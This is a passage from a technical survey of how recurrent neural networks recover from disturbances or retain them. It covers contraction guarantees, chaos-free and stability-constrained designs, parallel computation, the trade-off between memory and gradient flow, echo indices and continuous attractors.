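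The second result is closer to how people use such a network, since a language model normally receives a word at every step. Outside input can evidently keep the states of two copies from diverging, even when the network is chaotic on its own. But both copies received the same words. If each copy read its own output instead, a difference in state could lead to different words, which could push the states further apart. Neither run shows what happens in this closed loop. According to later experiments, trained text generators tend to fall into cycles there.

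Input doesn't always stabilise a network either. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analysed large random networks in which one gate sets how fast each unit changes and another scales its output. Input typically suppresses chaos in networks without gates, but with the output gate, a constant input can abruptly make a stable network strongly chaotic. A network that is stable at zero input may therefore be unstable in use, though the analysis doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

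### A network whose state decays to zero

Laurent and von Brecht's own design has the update

hₜ = θₜ ⊙ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + ηₜ ⊙ tanh(W xₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The two gates are

θₜ = σ(U₁hₜ₋₁ + V₁xₜ + b₁)

ηₜ = σ(U₂hₜ₋₁ + V₂xₜ + b₂)

and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Units influence one another only through the gates.

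The proof that this network can't be chaotic without input takes a few lines. If x is zero, the second term of the update vanishes. After one step every component of the state lies between −1 and 1, so the number inside the gate θ can never exceed some finite C, and the gate can never exceed σ(C), which is less than 1. Since |tanh(z)| ≤ |z|, each unit i satisfies

|hₜ(i)| ≤ σ(C) · |hₜ₋₁(i)|

Every component therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, and the state converges to zero from any starting point.

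With input, the state is still bounded by a similar argument, but two copies of the network started from different states need not converge, because the gates depend on the state. Suppose a single unit has θ = 0.5, a constant input with tanh(Wx) = 0.9, and η = σ(20h − 10). If the unit starts at 0, the gate η stays almost shut and the state remains near 0, but if it starts at 1, the gate stays almost open and the state settles near 1.34. The unit therefore has two attractors under the same constant input, so the absence of chaos at zero input is a much weaker guarantee than contraction.

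The chaos-free network nevertheless predicted text almost as well as an LSTM. Perplexity measures this as the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, with 5 million parameters each, the chaos-free network scored 106.3 and the LSTM 105.1. With 50 million parameters and dropout to limit overfitting, they scored 72.2 and 71.8. On a second corpus, they scored 142.0 and 139.9. Laurent and von Brecht conclude from these small gaps that the LSTM's ability to produce chaos can't explain its success at this task. They leave open whether the result extends to tasks that need longer memory. In a two-layer version of the chaos-free network, the slowest units in the first layer held information for 10 to 20 steps after the input stopped, and those in the second layer for about 100.

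### Stability as a condition of training

Miller and Hardt use a stricter definition of a stable network, which requires contraction by a factor λ below 1 at every step, whatever the input. A plain tanh network meets it if its recurrent weight matrix W has a norm below 1, but training alone doesn't keep the norm there. After every update, they therefore compute the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions, and reduce any that have reached 1.

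An LSTM needs more conditions because its gates multiply its cell. Let F be the largest value that any forget gate (the gate on the old cell) can reach, and measure each recurrent matrix by the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. It is then sufficient that

- the matrices for the input and output gates measure less than 1 − F
- the matrix that proposes new cell content measures at most (1 − F)/4
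- the matrix for the forget gate measures less than (1 − F)².

The square appears because the cell state can grow as large as 1/(1 − F), and it multiplies any error in the forget gate. Under these conditions, the network contracts in the ordinary sense over blocks of steps whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

To enforce the conditions, Miller and Hardt clipped the inputs and rescaled the rows of the matrices after each update, so that no forget gate could exceed 0.64. The cell therefore loses at least 36% of any stored value at each step and keeps at most about 1% after ten steps.

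Their bound on the network's memory comes from comparing it with a second copy that started from zero k steps ago and received only the last k inputs. If one input can move the state by at most B, the two copies were at most B/(1 − λ) apart when the second one started. They are now at most

λᵏB/(1 − λ)

apart. The k needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of that accuracy. A feed-forward network, which has no state and reads a fixed window of inputs, can therefore make nearly the same predictions. Miller and Hardt prove that this carries over to training, provided the size of the updates falls in proportion to 1/t. The full network and the windowed one then end up with nearly the same weights. They conjecture that a fixed window can approximate any recurrent network trained in practice.

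### What the constraint cost

Miller and Hardt compared constrained and unconstrained networks on four tasks. In the music task, the network predicts the next notes in Bach chorales. In slot filling, it labels each word in a travel query, for example as a departure city. Higher scores are better for slot filling, and lower scores are better for the other three tasks.

| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
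|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Making the plain networks stable barely reduced their performance and improved it on word-level language modeling. The comparison favored the unconstrained versions, because Miller and Hardt tuned the training settings for them and reused those settings for the stable ones. The stable LSTM matched its unconstrained version on music and nearly did so on slot filling, but it did much worse on language modeling. On character-level modeling, it did no better than the stable plain network, so the constraint removed the LSTM's entire advantage there.

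Miller and Hardt argue that this gap overstates how much stability harms performance. They took inputs from the training data and searched for the pair of states that the unconstrained LSTM would drive furthest apart. Over blocks of about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, even the worst pairs they found moved closer together, which fits the 70 steps that Laurent and von Brecht observed. The search could have missed a worse pair, so this does not prove contraction, but it is good evidence that an LSTM can be the better language model without keeping differences indefinitely. The stable version had lost nearly everything in its cell after ten steps, and it most likely scored poorly because the conditions were much stricter than contraction requires. Miller and Hardt suggest that weaker conditions could narrow the gap.

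Instability seemed to help in one case. When trained on short stretches of music, the unconstrained network expanded some differences by a factor of about 3.5 per step and predicted held-out music better than the constrained one. With longer stretches, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the benefit disappeared.

### Designs that contract by construction

A network can contract even if its weight matrix has a large norm. For example, two tanh units might each have a recurrent weight of 0.5, with the second also feeding the first through a weight of 10. A deviation of 0.01 in the second unit becomes about 0.1 in the first after one step, so the norm condition fails. But the first unit does not feed back to the second, so both deviations die out. If we count a deviation in the second unit at twenty times its size, the combined distance shrinks by at least 19% at every step. Contraction is much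 easier to establish when the designer can choose how to measure distance.

Recurrent equilibrium networks make that choice part of training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, combine a linear update with a layer of nonlinear units w that may feed one another within a step:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B₁wₜ + B₂xₜ + b

wₜ = φ(C hₜ₋₁ + D wₜ + E xₜ + c)

Here φ is any function with a slope between 0 and 1, such as tanh. The network contracts if there are a positive definite matrix P and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

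[P, −CᵀΛ; −ΛC, 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ] − [A, B₁]ᵀ P [A, B₁] ≻ 0

A semicolon starts a new row of blocks, and ≻ 0 means positive definite. The condition ensures that the squared distance δᵀPδ between two copies falls at every step, whatever their shared input.

Revay and colleagues avoid checking such an inequality after every update, which would be slow, by training a free matrix X instead of the weights. The matrix XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity is always positive definite, and they compute the weights from its blocks so that the inequality always holds. Every value of X therefore gives a contracting network, so gradient descent can update X without constraints.

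They tested the design on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft. Its error was slightly lower than an LSTM's, and its output was about a tenth as sensitive to small input changes as a plain recurrent network's. On a second benchmark, an electronic system, it was about a hundredth as sensitive. An older contracting design had an error of 24% on the aircraft data, against 16% for the new one, so much of the accuracy apparently lost to contraction was lost because of how the older design imposed it. Limiting sensitivity further raised the error to 20% with a guaranteed cap of 40 on how much the network could amplify an input change, and to 30% with a cap of 10. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) addresses how to shrink the state of such a network without losing either guarantee.

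Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, work in continuous time, where the equation gives the state's rate of change:

dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

One sufficient condition for stability is that W is invertible, the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2, has only negative eigenvalues, and the smallest of these in absolute value exceeds the largest singular value of W. The linear term then pulls two states together faster than the tanh term can push them apart.

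They wanted the pull to be weak, because a strongly stable network loses information quickly. They therefore built both A and W from a free matrix M:

(1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

The second term alone rotates the state. Rotation dominates as β approaches 1, and γ adds a uniform decay. Training can still move the network out of the stable region, although this tends to happen more slowly when β is close to 1. The network read 784-pixel images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and classified 99.4% correctly, compared with 97.3% for an LSTM with twice as many parameters. Under one standard attack, which alters the input to cause errors, it kept 93.0% accuracy on a shortened version of the task, while two related designs kept 88.5% and 84.7%. However, accuracy under attack only measures whether the final answer stays correct, and the state can remain displaced without changing the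 answer.

Another approach is to assemble a large network from small ones that already contract. This isn't automatically safe. Suppose two units each decay at rate 1, but each also receives twice the other's value. Equal deviations in both units then grow. If the second connection has weight −2 instead, their contributions to the change in squared distance cancel, and the deviation decays as if the units were unconnected. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, extend this to whole networks. If Lᵢⱼ is the matrix through which network j feeds network i, the combination contracts when

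Lᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ − Mᵢ⁻¹BⱼᵢᵀMⱼ

where the B matrices are free to train and each M defines the distance in which one component contracts. The connections can be arbitrarily strong. For the components themselves they derive five conditions. The one closest to Miller and Hardt's is g²WᵀPW − P ≺ 0 for some positive diagonal P, where g is the steepest slope of the activation function. With P equal to the identity, this says that the norm of W is less than 1/g. In one version they fixed the components and trained only the connections. Their combined networks set a record among stability-constrained recurrent networks on image tasks read one pixel at a time.

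Kozachkov and colleagues also point out that a continuous-time network can be unstable even if all the eigenvalues of every Jacobian have negative real parts. The directions of growth and decay can change over time, and a deviation can grow a little each time they do. Several earlier papers had mistakenly treated negative real parts as proof of stability.

For some problems, the designer wants a single attractor. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) studies networks that solve puzzles such as mazes by applying the same step repeatedly, with the puzzle as input each time. Older versions of these networks often had layers with norms above 1, and their states could overflow when a larger puzzle required more steps. Bear and colleagues keep the stretching factor just below 1, so the state converges to one solution determined by the puzzle. They avoid a much smaller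 factor because each step passes information only between neighbouring cells, so information from distant parts of the maze takes many steps to arrive.

### When the output becomes the input

All these guarantees compare two copies that receive the same input, and in closed loop the copies soon receive different ones. Suppose a change in the input moves the new state by at most L times as much, and a change in the state moves the prediction by at most G times as much. Then

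‖f(h, g(h)) − f(h′, g(h′))‖ ≤ (λ + LG)‖h − h′‖

so the closed loop contracts if λ + LG is below 1. For the tanh unit with recurrent weight 0.5, a readout weight of 0.2 passes this test and a readout weight of 1.5 fails it. A designer who wants a guarantee must therefore limit the readout as well as the recurrent part. Such a limit would rule out a faithful forecast of a chaotic signal.

For text there is no useful G, because the next input is a whole word. If two words have almost the same probability, an arbitrarily small change in the state can change which one is chosen, and the next inputs then differ by a fixed amount. If the inputs to the two copies never differ by more than Δ, contraction keeps their states within LΔ/(1 − λ) of each other in the long run. It brings the states back together only if both copies start producing the same words again.

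### Stability and parallel computation

Recent interest in stable recurrent networks comes from a more practical concern, computing speed. A recurrent network seems to need T sequential steps to process T inputs, while the graphics processors used in machine learning are fast because they do many calculations at once. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues found in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) that the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent largely determines whether a nonlinear network can be run efficiently in parallel.

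The method they analyse starts by guessing the entire trajectory. It then measures how far each guessed state is from the one the update rule would produce from the previous guessed state, rₜ = hₜ − f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and replaces f with its linear approximation around the guess. The resulting linear recurrence can be solved in parallel in time proportional to log T, and its solution becomes the next guess. The process repeats until all the mismatches rₜ vanish.

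Applying the network's rule many times can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the first guessed state is wrong by ε but all later states follow the rule exactly. The only mismatch is ε, at the first step, but if the network is chaotic, the end of the guessed trajectory may be completely wrong. A tiny mismatch in a chaotic network is therefore little evidence that the guess is close. If the network's largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, the initial error shrinks along the way, so a small mismatch implies a small error.

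Gonzalez and colleagues make this precise with a constant μ, which is small when the sum of squared mismatches has flat regions that slow the search. If ℓ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, then

(1/a) · (exp(ℓ) − 1)/(exp(ℓT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min((1/b) · exp(−ℓ(T − 1)), 1)

where a and b allow for temporary departures from the average rate. With both set to 1 and ℓ = −0.1, √μ stays above 0.095 however long the sequence is. With ℓ = +0.1 and T = 1,000, it is below 10⁻⁴³. For sufficiently stable networks, the total time grows at most as (log T)².

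In a family of random networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of repetitions rose sharply as the exponent crossed zero. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than ordinary computation for stable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that other search methods, including gradient descent, also need more steps as the exponent rises.

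A further test used observers, which reconstruct a system's full state from partial measurements. If a contracting observer follows the true state when started correctly, it also converges to that state when started incorrectly. Over 30,000 steps of the chaotic Lorenz system, the parallel method needed 30,000 repetitions to compute the system itself but three to compute a stable observer of it. Across nine chaotic systems, the observers needed 2 to 14 repetitions.

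Stability thus helps even when nothing disturbs the network. Gonzalez and colleagues mention two contemporary designs that use this benefit: a network that is contracting by construction, and a recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters whose designers clip the norms of its weight matrices. The language model's size suggests that stable nonlinear networks can be useful beyond small benchmarks.

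Fast parallel computation doesn't require contraction everywhere. Gonzalez and colleagues also simulated a noisy particle in a landscape with two wells. Nearby trajectories converge within each well and separate on the ridge between them. Because the particle spent most of its time in the wells, the exponent was −0.0145, and the number of repetitions grew more slowly than the length of the sequence.

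### The objection that one attractor means forgetting

Contraction erases information along with errors, so a network's recovery rate also limits how long it can retain information. With λ = 0.9, a difference between two states falls to 1% of its size within 44 steps. With λ = 0.99, this can take 458 steps. Slowing the decay to preserve useful inputs also preserves the effects of disturbances. Different parts of the state can decay at different rates, as in the two-layer chaos-free network, but an error in a slow part can last as long as the information there.

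The usual reply is that many tasks need only limited memory. Miller and Hardt argue that if a stable network does as well as an unconstrained one, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unconstrained network doesn't have it. They also varied the window of inputs available to unconstrained networks and found that longer windows improved predictions of words and music at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

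This evidence supports the reply for the tasks Miller and Hardt tested. It is weaker support for a claim about sequences in general, because a task may need long memory that neither the stable nor the unconstrained network learned to provide. In their language experiments, the influence of early inputs on later errors faded even in the unconstrained networks, both before and after training. When that influence is tiny, it contributes little to the gradient, so a network may fail to learn a long dependency that would have improved its predictions.

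The objection is decisive for some tasks. Sussillo and Barak's network had to hold three bits until the next pulse arrived, however long that took. A contracting network can do this for a while if it decays slowly, but after a long enough wait its eight possible memories will be so close together that even a little noise makes them impossible to tell apart.

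## The view that memory needs several attractors, so some disturbances must be permanent

Sussillo and Barak's network can hold three bits indefinitely because each of its eight memories is an attractor. On this view, a network with this kind of memory can't recover from every disturbance, however well it is trained. An input changes a stored bit by pushing the state into another attractor's basin, and noise that pushes the state equally far has the same effect. A designer can move the boundaries between basins but can't remove them without losing the memory.

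### Holding a bit against noise

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, list three requirements for a network that stores information. It must be able to keep the information for any length of time, noise must not erase it, and gradient descent must be able to train the network in a reasonable time. They show that the first two conflict with the third. (This is Yoshua Bengio. Samy Bengio led the work on scheduled sampling.)

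Their example is the single tanh unit, hₜ = tanh(whₜ₋₁ + uₜ). If the recurrent weight w is above 1, the unit has two attractors when there is no input, and the sign of its state can represent one bit. There is also a threshold u\*. Inputs smaller than u\* in size can never flip a unit that starts at one of its attractors, however long they last. At the threshold, the attractor is about to disappear and the slope there is exactly 1. Solving for that condition gives

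u\* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)

A larger weight therefore protects the bit better, but it also makes the slope at the attractors smaller, which makes training harder. To learn that an early input should set the bit, gradient descent uses the derivative of the error many steps later with respect to the state at that early step. This derivative contains the same product of Jacobians that determines how a deviation grows or shrinks, so a network that suppresses noise also suppresses the training signal at the same rate.

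| Recurrent weight | Threshold u\* | Slope at the attractor | Signal left after 10 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With a weight of 2, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the signal remains after 20 steps, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the conflict extends beyond this unit. Suppose that each step multiplies distances by at most λ < 1 everywhere within a distance d of the undisturbed trajectory. If noise adds at most (1 − λ)d to the state at each step, the state stays within d of that trajectory, because λd + (1 − λ)d = d. The bit is then safe, but gradients shrink at least as fast as λᵗ. Where the update stretches distances instead, gradients can survive, but a little noise may grow until it carries the state into another basin. The guarantee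 is conservative. For the unit with weight 2, it covers inputs up to about 0.3, although the unit withstands anything below 0.533.

They also trained the unit to remember which of two classes a sequence belonged to. Only the first few inputs carried this information, and the rest were noise. In 20-step sequences with 3 informative inputs, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight small. In a second test, with a weight of 1.25, success became extremely rare as the sequences grew longer. Vanishing gradients may not be the only cause, because the noise itself could flip the bit. The noise in this test had a variance of 0.2, so it was typically several times larger than the threshold at that weight, which is 0.08.

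One possible solution is to avoid sending gradients through a continuous state. *Credit Assignment through Time*, by Bengio and Frasconi, compared several alternatives on similar tasks. The best one gave the network a few discrete states and learned the probabilities of moving between them. Even this method had trouble when the transitions led from many states to few, because credit for a good result then spread over all the possible earlier states. This suggests that the shape of tanh isn't the only cause of the problem. A network corrects errors by merging different states, which makes it hard to tell which earlier state deserved the credit.

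A network can retain information even when its gradients vanish. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) notes that in a system with two basins of attraction, almost all small perturbations die out, yet the system can store one bit indefinitely because the bit is encoded by which basin the state occupies. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) likewise treats storing information and preserving gradients as related but distinct. The 1994 result therefore concerns learning to use a memory, and a network that already has suitable attractors can work well. Park and colleagues suggest that learning rules for such networks should not rely on gradients alone, and mention injected noise as one possible addition.

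### A weak input that lasts too long

The threshold also explains how a weak disturbance can do permanent damage. Consider the unit with weight 2 under a constant input b:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + b)

When b is zero, the upper attractor is at +0.957 and the boundary is at 0. As b becomes more negative, the attractor moves down and the boundary moves up. At b = −0.5 they are at about 0.80 and 0.59. At about −0.533 they meet at 0.71 and vanish, which leaves only the lower attractor. (Mathematicians call such a change in the set of attractors a bifurcation.)

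An input of −0.5 can therefore last forever without flipping the unit. The state settles at 0.80 and returns to 0.957 when the input ends. An input of −0.6 removes the upper attractor, so the state keeps falling, and whether the unit flips depends on how long the input lasts.

| Step | Input of −0.6 for 11 steps | Input of −0.6 for 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
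| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| 13 | 0.51 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| 16 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

If the input ends after 11 steps, the state is still positive and climbs back. If it lasts 12 steps, the state crosses 0, and the unit moves to −0.957 and stays there. The state spends most of the time before crossing near 0.7, where the attractor used to be and the state still moves slowly. With an input of −0.54, just past the threshold, the crossing takes about 40 steps.

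The unit recovers from a single pulse of −1.8, as the first section showed, but not from an input a third as strong that lasts 12 steps. Testing a network only with brief disturbances can therefore miss weak, longer ones from which it never recovers, such as a sensor reading slightly too low for a while.

### Why crossing a boundary makes gradients explode

If the input lasts 12 steps, a strength of −0.59 leaves the unit at +0.20, and it then moves to +0.957. A strength of −0.60 leaves the unit at −0.30, and it then moves to −0.957. A change of 0.01 in input strength therefore changes the final state by 1.9.

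Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, use basin boundaries to explain exploding gradients, which are sudden, very large gradients that can ruin a training run. If a tiny change in a weight moves the trajectory across a boundary, the later states change a lot, and so does the error. A plot of the error against the weight then has a steep wall. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shortens any gradient that exceeds a length limit but keeps its direction, so that one training step can't move the weights far from the wall.

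Kenji Doya suggested in 1993 that gradients explode when training crosses a bifurcation. Pascanu and colleagues argue that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An attractor may disappear without affecting a network whose state is in another basin. Gradients can also explode when the state crosses a boundary between basins, even if all the attractors stay the same. They use Doya's example of a unit with a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable constant input. The unit has only two bifurcations, but its state can cross a boundary at a whole range of inputs.

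They also object to treating inputs only as bounded noise, as the 1994 analysis did. Inputs are supposed to drive a network, and some input patterns may be meant to move the state out of its basin. They split each step into a fixed update that pulls the state toward an attractor and a shift that depends on the input. A shift that carries the state across the basin's boundary has a lasting effect unless later shifts push it back.

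Penalizing large recurrent weights can prevent exploding gradients, but Pascanu and colleagues object that it confines the network to a single attractor, which rules out long-term memory.

### Counting the stable responses

The attractors in these examples belong to a network with no input or constant input. In normal use the input keeps changing, so the state never settles at a fixed point. Ceni and colleagues therefore count whole trajectories. They call a trajectory a stable response to an input sequence if it extends through all past and future steps and uniformly attracts the trajectories near it. The echo index is the number of stable responses, provided they stay a minimum distance apart and almost every starting state leads to one of them. A contracting network has an echo index of 1 for every input sequence. The unit with weight 2 has an echo index of 2 for any sequence whose inputs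 stay below 0.5 in absolute value.

Their main results are easiest to state one at a time:

- Suppose that the inputs can never push the state out of some convex region, and that the update contracts everywhere inside it. Then exactly one trajectory stays in that region forever, and if it keeps away from the region's edge, it is a stable response. For the unit with weight 2 and inputs below 0.5, the states above 0.71 form one such region and the states below −0.71 form another.
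- If a network has n strongly attracting fixed points under a constant input, it has at least n stable responses to any input sequence that stays close enough to that constant.
- If the inputs are large enough and affect every unit strongly, only one stable response is left, whatever the recurrent weights. Large inputs push every unit onto the flat part of tanh, where differences between states shrink.

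The second and third results together imply that changing the input can change the echo index while the weights stay the same. Ceni and colleagues show this with a unit whose recurrent weight is 1.01. Without input, it has attractors at about ±0.17, and the threshold is about 0.0007. With random inputs up to 0.0006, ten starting states ended up on two trajectories. With inputs up to 0.01, all ten joined a single trajectory that kept switching between the neighborhoods of the two old attractors. With inputs up to 0.05, they again joined one trajectory, which wandered around 0.

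Stronger inputs thus made this unit better at recovering from a perturbation of its state, but only because it could no longer keep a bit. Ceni and colleagues show that a network with several stable responses can always lose all but one if large enough inputs arrive, even in the distant future. Guaranteeing that the network keeps its memory therefore requires a limit on every input, not just on their average.

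They also found a gap in the usual definition of the echo state property, which asks only whether the infinite past determines the present state. Their example is

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(uₜhₜ / (1 + |hₜ|))

where u is 1/1.5 before step 0 and 1.5 from then on. Before step 0 every state shrinks toward 0, so the only trajectory with an infinite past is the one that stays at 0, and the property holds. From step 0 onward, 0 repels, and every other state moves toward one of two values. The network satisfies the definition but can't recover from a perturbation at 0.

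Near a boundary, it may take a long time to see which response the network will follow. In a network of two units, Ceni and colleagues started two runs from states that differed by 10⁻¹¹. The runs stayed practically identical for about 230 steps, then separated and moved to different responses. Measuring the distance between them after 100 steps would have suggested that the network had recovered.

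One experiment tested whether training produces several stable responses, using a network of 500 units trained on a task that needs one bit of memory. Brief pulses switched the context on or off about every 100 steps. One output had to report the current context, and the other had to copy one of two input signals when the context was on and the other signal when it was off. After training, with the pulses turned off, runs from 100 random starting states all converged on one of two trajectories, one for each context. Both trajectories were complicated because they followed the changing input signals. The result fits the view well, because the task requires two stable responses and two appeared, though a hundred runs can't rule out a third with a small basin of attraction.

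Ceni and colleagues note that an echo index above 1 may be a sign of faulty training if the task calls for only one response. The index alone can't show which differences between states the task needs. It also doesn't measure how far the state is from a boundary, so two networks with the same index can tolerate very different disturbances.

### Noise during training can form stable clusters

If a network needs several attractors, training can at least make them strong. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) did this in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* by adding noise to the state during training. A regular language is a set of strings that can be recognized by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each symbol. For example, an automaton needs only two states, even and odd, to recognize strings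 with an even number of a's.

Their networks had 20 tanh units and the update

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + hₜ₋₁ ⊙ n + b)

where n is a vector of fresh random numbers with mean 0. Units near +1 or −1 absorb most of the noise, because tanh is flat there, and training therefore pushes the active units toward these extremes. They also penalized large weights, which silences units that the task doesn't need. Because the noise is multiplied by the unit's previous state, it leaves silent units alone.

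The states of the trained networks formed tight clusters. One network was trained on a language in which a string is correct if it has no odd-length run of b's after an odd-length run of a's. It used only 4 of its 20 units, and its states formed 8 clusters. A given symbol moved every state in a cluster to the same next cluster. Several clusters were equivalent, and merging them gave the smallest automaton that recognizes the language, which has 5 states. Another network added numbers in base 4, one digit at a time. It used 6 units, and only one of them fed back into the recurrent layer, presumably to store the carry.

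Oliva and Lago-Fernández also tested recovery directly, which few of the studies of closed-loop generation did. They started the network in a cluster, added random noise to its state and fed it symbols. In 1,000 trials, the states were widely scattered at first but converged on the center of the correct cluster within about two steps. For two of the tasks, they repeated the test with every cluster, every string of five symbols and three noise levels, and the scatter fell almost to zero within a few steps each time. The largest noise had a size of 0.2, while an active unit's value can differ by nearly 2 between clusters. The test therefore shows strong recovery inside the basins but doesn't locate their boundaries.

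Accuracy on long strings is a harder test, because small errors have time to add up. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks for each language on strings of at most 100 characters, then tested them on 100 strings of a million characters. In both languages they plotted, accuracy stayed at 100%. An LSTM trained without this noise began to fail at around 300,000 characters in one language and much earlier in the other, where the network must remember the first character until the end. The LSTM differs in both design and noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The clusters explain why the noisy network doesn't drift, because each step removes most of any error before the next one can add to it.

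Other methods train the return to an attractor more directly. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) cleans up the state with an attractor network, which turns a partial or corrupted pattern into a well-formed one. *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* explains why training a network to restore patterns works better than training it to hold them. A network trained only to hold its examples can acquire extra fixed points unrelated to them. Restoring corrupted examples requires a large basin around each memory, which suppresses these extra fixed points.

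### Giving a network more attractors before training

The 1994 dilemma suggests that gradient descent will have difficulty creating attractors for a long memory. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether creating them first helps. They took network states from many input sequences, ran the network from each state under the same constant input for up to 10,000 steps, and counted the distinct end points. Dividing this count by the number of starting states gives a score that is close to 0 when all the states reach the same end point and 1 when each reaches a different one.

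Most standard gated networks had a single attractor before training. On tasks that required a long memory, the error began to fall only when the score began to rise. In one comparison of three training runs, only the run that reached and kept a high score succeeded. This correlation doesn't show which change causes the other, since learning the task might create the attractors.

The warm-up procedure is better evidence because it changes the number of attractors before the task begins. It replaces the count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can increase, then applies about 100 updates using input sequences from the task but no correct answers. It raises the number of *reachable* attractors, those the task's inputs can lead to, because an attractor that no input reaches can't store anything.

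The networks then had to remember the first number in a sequence of up to 600 random numbers. After 50 rounds of training, the average squared error was above 0.5 for standard networks and below 0.001 for those with warm-up. In a maze where a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a 200-step corridor, warmed-up networks generally found the best strategy sooner. But an LSTM with a special initialization for long memories did poorly with or without warm-up.

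Warm-up did not help networks recognize handwritten digits from shuffled pixels, and it made the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit worse. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to a loss of precision, since a network that stores information only in its choice of attractor can represent only a limited number of values. They therefore split each layer in half and warmed up only one half, leaving the other free to respond in finer detail. This design was always among the best on the four supervised tasks. It did especially well when 472 blank rows separated the shuffled image from the answer, a task that needs both precision and a long memory.

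To store a normally distributed number with an average squared error of 0.001, a network needs about 50 separate values. The training procedure might create that many attractors, or it might create states that drift so slowly that they stay distinct for the whole test without being attractors. The score on the memory task isn't always enough to distinguish these cases.

### Storing a quantity on a line or a ring

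A continuous attractor is a line, ring or other continuous set of fixed points. Nearby states move toward the set, but nothing moves a state along it, so a state's position on the set can store a quantity such as an angle. Neuroscientists use continuous attractors to explain how animals track the direction they are facing.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

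dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

As long as both units are between 0 and 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point. If noise changes the sum, the deviation decays exponentially at rate 2. If noise changes the difference x₁ − x₂, which is the stored quantity, the change is permanent. Gradients do not vanish in that direction either. The network avoids the 1994 dilemma, which assumes that each attractor pulls states in from every direction, but it cannot correct errors in the stored quantity.

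Continuous attractors also depend on exact weights, because almost any change in the weights destroys the line of fixed points. In the example, each unit inhibits the other with a strength of exactly 1. If the strength is 0.99, the difference between the units shrinks by about 1% per unit of time and every state ends up at one fixed point. If it is 1.01, the difference grows until one unit is at 0 and the other at 1, which gives two attractors. Brains and trained networks can't set their weights exactly, so this looks like a serious objection to the idea.

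Ságodi and colleagues reply that much of the structure survives. They use a theorem by Neil Fenichel, which shows that if the continuous attractor is bounded and attracts nearby states strongly enough, a small change in the update rule leaves a set of the same shape close to the original. States still move quickly toward this set, which they call a slow manifold, then drift slowly along it. A smaller change makes the drift slower. If the fastest drift is v, the average error in the stored quantity after time t is at most vt. With a drift of at most 0.001 per step, for example, the average error after 100 steps is at most 0.1. The network therefore stores the quantity accurately for a limited time, even though its long-run behavior has changed completely.

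They then trained plain networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units, with 64, 128 or 256 units each, to remember an angle or to update one from a signal for turning speed, while adding noise to the state. The group analyzed the networks that had learned the task well, and all of them had a slow ring. Most often, the ring contained stable fixed points with saddles between them, but some networks had slow cycles instead. Over the 256 steps used in training, the error stayed within the predicted bound.

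Networks that had performed equally well in training could behave very differently over longer times. On a ring with fixed points, the stored angle drifts to the nearest stable point, and the final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. With ten evenly spaced stable points, the network eventually corrects a displacement of less than 18° from any of them, but it also erases the difference between any two angles that drift to the same point. On a ring that had become a slow cycle, the angle kept moving until the memory was lost.

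## The view that most deviations fade, and what experiments on text generation show

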